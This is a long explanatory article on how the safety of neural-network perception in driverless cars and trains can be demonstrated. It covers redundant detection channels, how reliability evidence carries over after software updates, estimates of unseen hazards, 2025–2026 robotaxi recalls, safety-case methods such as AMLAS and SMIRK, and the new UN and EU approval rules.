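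Butler and Finelli made this objection to software written in several versions by separate teams. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Experiments can therefore disprove independence for unreliable systems, but they can't establish it for very reliable ones. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would allow. Separately trained networks differ from separately written programs, but they also face the same hard cases.

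### A rail example with six channels

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, rely on redundant obstacle detection for a freight train with no staff on board and a top speed of 120 km/h. They allow at most 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour. Each detection module has two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. They assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, so a module misses 0.16 per cent (0.04² = 0.0016) if the channels are independent.

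The train encounters an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice a day. With one module, this would give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ undetected obstacles per hour, far above the target. They therefore combine three modules and let the train brake unless all three agree that the track is clear:

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This rate is almost 300 times better than required, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. But the calculation assumes that all six channels are independent. If all three modules shared just 1 per cent of a single module's misses, the rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, thirteen times the target. The design meets the target only if that share is below about 0.08 per cent.

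Gleirscher and colleagues propose to check independence by identifying the pixels that mattered most to each channel's decision and applying a standard statistical test for dependence between the two sets. If the test finds dependence, the developers retrain the network. This could reveal channels that work in much the same way, but a test that finds no dependence does not show that the dependence is below 0.08 per cent. The pixels are also a poor guide to whether the channels make the same errors. Two good detectors should both concentrate on the obstacle, which makes their pixels similar, while two detectors that use different pixels can still both miss a grey rock on grey ballast.

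Fog and snow are treated separately, and at least one channel is expected to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. This is a reasonable precaution against complete loss of vision, but it does not help when haze leaves the images usable and hides distant obstacles from all six cameras.

### When the software changes

An update changes the miss probability, so the count of failure-free encounters starts again. In Kalra and Paddock's example, the 100 cars drive about 1.8 million miles a month, so a company that updates its software monthly would fall far short of 275 million miles with any single version.

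Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version an assessor may keep for a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to support the claim with 90 per cent prior confidence. How much of that evidence the assessor may keep depends on how sure they are that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death for the new version |
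|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, although the assessor has more information, because the 90 per cent prior confidence applies only to the old version. The assessor knows about the new version only through its comparison with the old one, and a 20 per cent chance that it is worse is large. If the development process directly justifies the same 90 per cent confidence in the new version, the assessor can start again from that figure and needs 69 million miles. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to another city.

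Certainty that an update did no harm is hard to justify for a retrained network, because its developers cannot inspect the change line by line. They can compare the versions on recorded encounters:

P(new version misses) ≤ P(old version misses) + P(new version misses, old version detects)

If the new version detects everyone the old one did in n encounters, the last term is at most 3/n. Keeping it below 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million encounters, but the developers can replay recordings instead of driving again. This works only if the recordings include the raw sensor data, the sensors haven't changed, and nobody has used those encounters for training or debugging.

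Other evidence is easier to reuse after an update. The number of encounters per hour, the ground truth labels and the brake tests do not depend on the network. The share of misses that end in a collision may change, though, if the new version misses pedestrians in different situations.

Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for spreading the required testing over time. A company begins with a limited deployment, and each period without a failure supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. As that evidence accumulates, the company can expand the deployment. This keeps the risk small while the evidence is weak, but part of the test takes place on public roads with passengers and pedestrians.

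## Hazardous conditions missing from the tests

A company that expands its deployment step by step will meet conditions that its tests never included. No company can drive enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate, so developers rely largely on tests of conditions they know. They would learn almost nothing from testing a detector on another 10,000 pedestrians in dry daylight about how well it detects them in smoke from a burning building.

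### Estimating how much is still unseen

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new while he was breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation is of a kind never seen before is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

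Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours, and analysts sort the unusual conditions it meets into kinds, such as "flooded lane" or "police officer directing traffic". If 40 kinds occurred exactly once, new kinds will appear about 40/100,000 times per hour, or once every 2,500 hours.

The estimate works because the probability of seeing a kind exactly once determines how much that kind is expected to add to the rate of new kinds still to come. If a kind occurs at random with rate λ, it occurs exactly once in T hours with probability λT × e^(−λT) and not at all with probability e^(−λT). A kind that has not occurred adds λ to the rate of new kinds, so each kind's expected contribution is λ × e^(−λT), which is the probability that it occurs exactly once, divided by T. Adding these contributions over all kinds shows that the expected rate of new kinds equals the expected number of kinds seen once,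 divided by T, however many kinds there are and however rare each one is.

The standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂)/T, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If 10 kinds occurred twice, the standard error is about 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the estimate is fairly precise.

Collisions from new conditions stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour only if at most one new condition in 40,000 ends in a collision. Neither the fleet's record nor a record of near misses is enough to establish this. Even if none of the 40 single events led to a collision, the upper bound on the probability of a collision would still be 3/40 per event.

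The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide the conditions. If they treat every fire as a separate kind, they will count many more kinds seen only once than if they use one category for smoke, so they have to fix the categories in advance. Unrecorded events make the estimate too low, and a car that drives through smoke without detecting it may leave no record. The estimate applies only to the same mix of roads and weather, so the analysts need a new one when the fleet moves to a city with snow.

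### The heavy-tail argument

When a surprise occurs in testing, developers usually fix the problem and continue testing. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a vehicle safe enough. If there are very many kinds of surprise and each is very rare, fixing one hardly changes how often surprises occur overall.

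The invented example below starts with one dangerous surprise per 1,000 hours and assumes that developers permanently fix each kind of surprise after it first occurs. The columns differ only in the number of kinds of surprise.

| Hours driven | Rate with 10 kinds | Rate with 100,000 kinds | Rate if each group causes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
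| 100,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 million | Practically 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 billion | Practically 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 100,000 kinds, the developers make about 100 repairs in the first 100,000 hours and reduce the rate by only 0.1 per cent. In the mixed case, the rate halves in the first 100,000 hours, which looks like steady progress, but then barely changes for millions of hours.

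Developers can use the Good-Turing counts to tell which case they are in. In 100,000 hours without repairs, each kind would occur about ten times if there were ten kinds. If there were 100,000 kinds, about 100 would occur once and almost none twice.

Learning from a large fleet's driving works well for hazards that recur every few weeks, but it is slow for those that the whole fleet meets once in a decade. In October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013, Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. At 25 miles per hour, that is 80,000 hours a week, so the fleet would drive 100,000 hours in nine days but would take 24 years to drive 100 million.

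Fixing one failure may also fix others. A detector retrained on people with umbrellas may also get better at recognising people with surfboards. If so, fewer hazardous conditions need separate fixes than a list of surprises suggests. Developers can check this by leaving some kinds of cases out of the training data and testing on them.

Developers can also narrow the operational design domain, which removes hazards nobody has thought of along with the known ones. A car that never drives on freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone of any kind. This works well when the boundary can be drawn on a map. But floods and smoke have no fixed location, so the car depends on forecasts or its own perception to avoid them.

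### Six recalls

Recalls of US robotaxis in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of which conditions cause problems on the road. These recalls usually involve a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. The figures below come from the companies' filings with NHTSA and, for the two November recalls, from press reports.

| Recall | Hazardous condition | Vehicles | Reported events | Remedy | What the company blames |
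|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software | Decision-making |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | 1 | Narrower ODD, final remedy in development | Response after detection |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | 3,871 | 13 | New software, operational changes | Recognition, decision-making or both |
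| Zoox, July 2026 | Heavy smoke at a fire | 105 | 1 | New software | Detection and response |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving, final remedy in development | No cause in Waymo's statement |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Officer directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software | No cause in Waymo's statement |

NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank in the four filings from December to July. The last column is therefore based on the companies' descriptions of the defect.

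In the flood case, an empty Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping after the car has detected the flooded lane. This suggests that the fault was in the decision to drive on, but Waymo does not state whether the car had misjudged the depth, which would be a perception error. The road's speed limit was 40 mph, which some press reports gave as the car's speed.

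The construction-zone filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers two groups of events. In Phoenix in April, six cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo attributes the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording does not establish how many of the seven Bay Area cars had recognised the cones.

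Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a single event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet marked with cones. An empty Zoox car drove into the scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. Zoox wrote that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", a description that covers both perception and response without separating them.

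According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for school buses and then moved off too early. Perception was not the stated problem. Waymo had programmed the cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, and the software in some cars then calculated that they were in the way of the bus. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles that July, but with earlier software. An update can therefore create a new hazard in a familiar scene, which the table on the heavy tail does not allow for.

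In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls covering its whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

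An earlier Zoox filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), also describes lost tracking of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user close to the vehicle. Zoox considered this fault highly unlikely while the vehicle was moving. Tests that score each frame separately can miss such failures, because a detector can't be expected to find someone who is out of view. Testers need sequences in which a person disappears from view and the correct output is that the person is probably still there.

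### Foreseeable conditions

The filings contain evidence from before these events that the hazards were foreseeable. Waymo's car detected the flood, and its cars normally stopped for school buses. Zoox wrote that its update enhances an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The construction zones in Phoenix were planned in advance.

Emergency scenes were also a known problem for the industry. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* describes a video of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near a shooting in Austin in March 2026. Reuters's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, shortly before the recall, the top US road-safety official spoke of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

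The developers had foreseen the general conditions, but the cars failed in particular versions of them, such as a flood on a faster road or a fire without cones. The filings do not describe the tests, so it is unclear whether the developers never tested these versions or tested them badly, but either is more likely than that nobody could have imagined them. The school-bus fault is the least obvious because it arose only when two sensible rules conflicted. A standard test with a stopped bus would have exposed it only if the car also concluded that it was blocking the bus.

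These cases only partly support Koopman's argument. Each general condition has many versions, and a repair for one may not cover the next. But the construction-zone events were not individually rare, with 13 in less than six weeks. Fixing problems as they appear should work well for hazards that common, but it did not work here because the repairs were incomplete. The heavy-tail calculation assumes perfect repairs. If each repair removed 80 per cent of a hazard's occurrences, it would take six repairs to bring the hazard's rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the average wait for the next event would grow fivefold after each one.

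### Repeats after a fix

Waymo's problem with freeway closures recurred after each of three attempts to control it. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the response to closures, but the Bay Area events followed in May. Waymo installed new software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards. Three of these events happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating conditions to reduce exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Nobody was hurt in them.

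On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways without waiting for another fix, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban covers operation and testing and will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. Evidence that the next fix works will have to come from simulation, closed tracks or other states. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* mentions possible freeway tests outside California with human safety drivers.

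Waymo responded to the April event by narrowing the ODD to exclude more times and places with a high risk of flooding, but this did not keep its cars out of floodwater. On 22 May, the Dallas Observer reported that the company had paused service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta. A complete ban on freeway driving is more dependable, because a car can check the type of road on its map.

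It is less clear whether the school-bus fix worked. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November 2025, after what its filing calls "successful validation". On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. A recall query requests information and is not a finding that the fix failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026.

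NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without the total, it is hard to judge the fix from the fact that most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards lasted almost a year. If there were 20 incidents before and 30 after, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 2.6. The fix could therefore have prevented many incidents, but it did not prevent all of them.

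In a later incident with a different cause, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Koopman recommends that a vehicle recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation so that it can stay safe. Here the car asked for help but received a wrong answer. A test of the new software alone would not have exposed this failure, so validation also has to include the people who answer such questions.

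### How much evidence a fix needs

Quiet months on the road are weak evidence that a fix has worked. Suppose a hazard occurred n times before the fix and has not occurred since, although the fleet has driven k times as far. If the fix had no effect, the probability of such a good result would be

(1 / (1 + k))ⁿ

For this to be at most 5 per cent, k has to be at least 20^(1/n) − 1. After a single event, as with Zoox, the fleet would have to drive 19 times as far without another. That would show that the rate had fallen, but it wouldn't show whether the rate had fallen enough.

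With the 13 construction-zone events, the formula gives about a quarter of the earlier driving. But these events happened on only three days, and cars on the same day probably met the same roadworks. If each day counts as one event, the formula gives 1.7 times the earlier driving. The comparison also requires similar exposure to roadworks, so miles on freeways without them should not count.

Developers can get results faster by staging the condition on a track or simulating it. They have to vary it beyond the original incident, for example by moving the cones, changing the signs and adding a vehicle that hides part of the closure. As with any final test set, a separate team should withhold some incidents from the people who make the repair. If the team withheld seven of the 13 construction-zone events and the new software passed all seven, the upper bound on the software's probability of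 failure in similar events would still be about 35 per cent, even if the seven were independent. Simulated variations can add many more cases, provided the simulated cones affect the detector as real ones do.

### What recalls leave out

Recalls show only the hazards that testing missed. A company with five recalls may have found 995 other hazards before deployment or only five, and its recall record would look the same. The number of recalls also depends on how far a fleet drives, how closely the company and others watch it, and how readily the company files recalls. Cameras on buses in Austin record vehicles that pass illegally, but a car that briefly fails to detect a pedestrian may go unnoticed if it hits no one.

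An accident in a familiar condition does not prove that the tests have a gap. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating the case (PE26001). The scene closely resembles a standard test in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked van. Depending on how close the car was when the child became visible, even a perfect detector might not have given it enough time to stop.

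To estimate how many hazards remain, a company could compare two independent searches, a method that biologists use to count animals. If testing found 60 hazards, the fleet met 30, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total is

60 × 30 / 20 = 90

The two lists together contain 70 different hazards, so about 20 would still be unknown. This estimate is too low if the hazards that testers find easily are also the ones the fleet encounters often, which is likely. The estimate also requires a list of the hazards that testing caught, which recall filings do not contain.

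## Safety cases and approval rules

Before a car with a learned pedestrian detector goes on sale, someone must decide whether the scenario tests, simulator results and encounter counts together justify the sale. Manufacturers present this evidence in a safety case, whose argument should be "clear, comprehensive and defensible", according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

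Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which they divide a claim into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. They also record the context and the assumptions. For the pedestrian example, part of the argument might be:

- **Claim:** missed detections cause at most 10⁻⁸ pedestrian collisions per hour within the ODD.
- **Smaller claim:** the car has at most 0.5 encounters per hour. Evidence: traffic recordings.
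- **Smaller claim:** perception misses at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Evidence: encounter counts and a check of the labels.
- **Smaller claim:** at most a tenth of misses end in a collision. Evidence: closed-loop tests.
- **Assumption:** the sensors and software in the car are the ones the engineers tested.

A reviewer can see from such a diagram which claim lacks evidence. Combining claims lowers confidence. If each of the three smaller claims rests on a 95 per cent confidence bound, the union bound guarantees only 85 per cent confidence that all three hold. To guarantee 95 per cent overall, each claim needs about 98.3 per cent. The assumption has no confidence level, so a reviewer has to judge it from inspections and records.

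### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) guides developers in building a safety case for a learned component while they develop it. Paterson and colleagues demonstrate it on a camera detector for stop signs.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's safety requirements follow from the vehicle's hazards | Detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 m, report false signs in under 1% of frames, locate signs to within 1.2 m |
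| 2. Requirements for the network | Measurable targets capture those safety requirements | mAP of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that UK roads don't have, add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The choice of network and training method is justified | Log each decision, then choose the version with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms |
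| 5. Verification | The network meets its targets on data that its developers have not used | Test extreme cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements in the vehicle | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer and monitor the component in use |

At each stage, developers fill in a template for that part of the argument with their own claims and evidence. If a test fails, they may have to return to an earlier stage, for example to collect more images of fog.

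The stage 1 requirements come from a calculation like the one for pedestrians, starting from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The frame rate and the decision software then determine how many frames must contain a detection. Paterson and colleagues give the results, 95 per cent and 80 m, without the intermediate numbers, so a reader cannot check the results.

As with pedestrians, a detector can meet a per-frame limit and still miss a sign for the whole encounter. If the 95 per cent is an average over all signs, the detector could find 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never find the twentieth. At ten frames per second, a false-detection rate of 1 per cent allows one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so later software would have to discard almost all of them.

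Stage 2 replaces the three requirements with a single mAP target. Because mAP does not measure position in metres, Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that an mAP of 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three. They say the choice of precise metrics is still an open question.

In stage 3, the developers need images of every viable combination of six factors: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The example gives three or four values for each factor, which makes 1,728 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5 per cent of signs in one combination, the developers must test it on at least 59 different signs without a miss. Testing all the combinations would take about 102,000 signs, minus those for impossible combinations.

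The verification data in stage 5 deliberately contain a larger share of difficult cases than real driving, so developers need to weight the pass rate by exposure, meaning how often each case occurs in real driving, as they do for a scenario catalogue. In an illustrative result, the detector's mAP falls below 0.90 once the synthetic fog level exceeds 0.5. Developers may then argue that the detector is robust if fog in operation stays below that level, but they need to know what real visibility a level of 0.5 corresponds to.

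Stage 6 addresses changes between development and use. For example, the car's computer may store the network's weights with less precision, which can worsen detection. Monitoring covers the detector's performance and changes in its surroundings that may make the original requirements inadequate. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to build monitors that show whether the evidence remains valid over the vehicle's life.

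### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in an industry-grade simulator. Both the software and the safety case are available under an open-source licence. Borg and colleagues believe their work is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators.

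SMIRK detects pedestrians with a YOLO network. Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD, but the safety case was still large because AMLAS requires 34 documents, data sets and other pieces of evidence. They tested the detector on its own and the complete braking system in the simulator, partly because Ul Haq and colleagues had found that open-loop tests miss many safety violations. They did not attempt formal proofs because testing is much more mature than formal proof for networks like SMIRK's.

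The training images came from the simulator, and Borg and colleagues concluded that this particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulated street contains only the objects someone put there, so it may lack the shop-window mannequins and life-size advertisements of runners found on real streets. A low false-alarm rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the system won't brake for a poster on a real road.

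SMIRK also has an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks during operation whether an input differs too much from the training data. Such a monitor can protect against unfamiliar objects, but it also adds errors. If a monitor wrongly rejects one real pedestrian in 1,000 throughout the encounter, and a rejection prevents braking, the system misses at least 10⁻³ of its encounters, 5,000 times the limit in the pedestrian example. If a rejection triggers braking instead, the vehicle stops unnecessarily for unfamiliar but harmless objects. The monitor therefore needs its own requirements and tests. Tests with simulated objects have the same weakness as the simulated negative examples.

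Borg and colleagues also found that the formula for choosing among trained versions contains decisions about safety. Suppose version A misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and gives false alarms in 0.1 per cent of cases, while B has 1 per cent of each. A team might choose the version with the lower value of

misses + w × false alarms

Under the formula, B is better if w is below about 1.1, and A is better if w is above that. The whole team has to agree on w, because it represents how much worse a false alarm is than a miss. Borg and colleagues add that object detection scores are hard to interpret without training, so the team may need some before deciding.

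Borg and colleagues claim to have shown sufficient evidence for the learned component in SMIRK, but only for a simulated car in a very restricted setting. Using the detector in a real car would require evidence from real cameras, and further evidence for each type of road or weather added. Borg and colleagues offer their safety case as a starting point for research on such extensions.

### The UN rules of June 2026

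On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The official notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object to the UN Regulation on driverless vehicles, "Draft United Nations Regulation No. [185]", whose bracketed number is still provisional. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for the UN Regulation.

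According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a vote by WP.29 formally establishes the Global Technical Regulation, and each signatory then begins its own process to adopt all or part of it. A manufacturer does not have to follow the regulation until a country adopts it into its national rules.

Under the new framework, a manufacturer must submit a safety case and maintain a safety management system, the procedures it uses to control risk from design to retirement. UN News reports that auditors check this system and that manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The performance standard is that of a competent and careful human driver.

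Manufacturers also have to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises in *ADS* (2026) a June proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For example, a company might state that its simulator is valid for cameras in daylight but not for lidar in heavy rain. A reviewer could then reject simulated results for the van scene at dusk.

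An authority can run its own tests to check the manufacturer's claims. A few dozen track tests can expose a bad detector or a false statement about the ODD, but they cannot confirm a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Reporting continues after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles also have to record safety-relevant data. The manufacturer still has to search its recordings to find pedestrians whom the perception system failed to detect but who came to no harm.

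GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a WP.29 meeting in March. At the meeting, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

A separate guidance document is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. It may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The UN Regulation could therefore apply for about two months before the guidance is final, although authorities can already consult the drafts.

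The definition of "other road user" is also unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that it include animals. Other experts noted that the draft already lists animal behaviours, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. The definition affects what a perception team's detector has to find and what counts as a miss.

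### Simulator credibility in the European Union

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that the complete toolchain is credible. The regulation lists five properties to assess, and the last column of the table applies them to the van scene.

| Property | What the assessment covers | Question about the van scene |
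|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do and what risks its use involves | Can it reproduce a wet coat at dusk? |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Does the detector find real and simulated pedestrians at the same distances? |
| Correctness | Whether the data and algorithms are sound | Is the pedestrian's label in the right place? |
| Usability | What training users need and how well the process is managed | Can the team reproduce a test with the right software version? |
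| Fitness for purpose | Whether the toolchain suits this system and its ODD | Does it cover the sensors and weather in the safety case? |

Developers therefore have to check the software itself and compare its results with physical tests. They must also examine how uncertain the results are and how sensitive they are to the inputs. In the van scene, they might vary the coat's reflectivity to see how much the detection distance changes. If a small change in reflectivity decides whether the car stops in time, they need accurate measurements of real coats.

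The regulation does not set a single numerical limit for the difference between simulation and reality. This is reasonable, because a position error of 20 cm may be harmless at 50 m but critical when a car stops next to a pedestrian. But the manufacturer has to choose how to measure the difference, preferably not by image similarity alone, and justify the limit it sets.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. In the annex on assessment, it replaced only one figure, about distances at turnings and crossings, and one paragraph, about suppliers and other partner organisations. The credibility assessment did not change.

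The amendment's main subject is automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Under the earlier scheme, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The amendment makes it possible to lift this limit for valet parking and adds tests specific to valet parking. In one test, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp.

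These tests look much more like a conventional examination, but important parts still depend on judgement. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy, unless the authority objects to the specification or demands further tests.

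Passing once at each of the eight locations is also weak statistical evidence. Even if the eight tests were a random sample of real obstacles, the upper bound on the failure probability would be about 31 per cent. The tests can show that the function exists and works in basic situations, but other evidence must support the claim that it rarely fails.

### AI components, railways and aircraft

The UN and EU rules apply to the whole vehicle, while ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, gives guidance for its AI components. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, neither of which describes in detail how to specify a training set or argue that a trained network is safe. It covers safety requirements for AI components, data, testing, monitoring in use and the assurance argument. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the automotive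 guidance that AMLAS has supported. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor AMLAS sets an acceptable miss rate, so developers have to derive one from the vehicle and its use.

Railways have a detailed approval system for conventional software, but it does not fit trained networks. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose dividing a driverless train's control system into conventional and learned parts. Assessors would approve the conventional parts under the existing European rail standards and the learned obstacle detection under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous systems. This keeps the uncertain part of the safety case small, because the train's reaction to an obstacle follows fixed rules that engineers can verify.

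Peleska and colleagues conclude that assessors could approve such freight and metro trains, but not high-speed passenger trains. They found no published evidence that camera-based obstacle detection is reliable above 120 km/h. Their analysis is a thought experiment. At the time, no train without staff on board had full approval for open tracks, where people and animals can get onto the line. Driverless metros had run for decades, but on protected tracks, where the train does not depend on a neural network to find people. The conclusion about freight trains depends on the doubtful assumption that six camera channels fail independently.

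In aviation, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a comparable approach in a 2024 concept paper. Its "learning assurance" adds checks on data management, training and the trained model to the usual steps of aircraft software development. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked on a joint process standard for aeronautical products with machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324, which also emphasises a documented process with evidence at each step. Paterson and colleagues describe work by Denney and Pai on a pilotless aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network. During operation, indicators show whether the safety case still holds, and the system has defined ways to recover if it does not.

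### Why regulators prefer arguments to pass marks

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's overview, contrasts the UN safety case with a "single, bright-line performance metric". Such a metric would be hard to justify for perception, because the performance required depends on the vehicle and how it is used. A detector with an mAP of 0.90 may be adequate for a slow parking system with several other sensors but dangerous in a lorry on a motorway. Even a fixed limit on missed encounters would not suit every vehicle, since it would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

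Developers can also train a detector to pass a fixed test. If they know that the examiner will use a 1.2 m dummy in a blue jacket, they can train the detector on that dummy. In a safety case, they have to explain why the results also apply to other people. They can also update the case as the product changes. Consumer Reports welcomes the requirement to maintain it, because updates and new operating areas can invalidate earlier claims.

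These are strong arguments against using one score as the whole test, but they do not show that authorities will be able to recognise a bad safety case.

### Bias, discretion and secrecy

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants approval. They begin with the claim that the vehicle is safe and look for evidence to support it, which makes confirmation bias likely. This happened with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the relevant fire hazards, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A company with millions of miles of robotaxi driving could make the same mistake.

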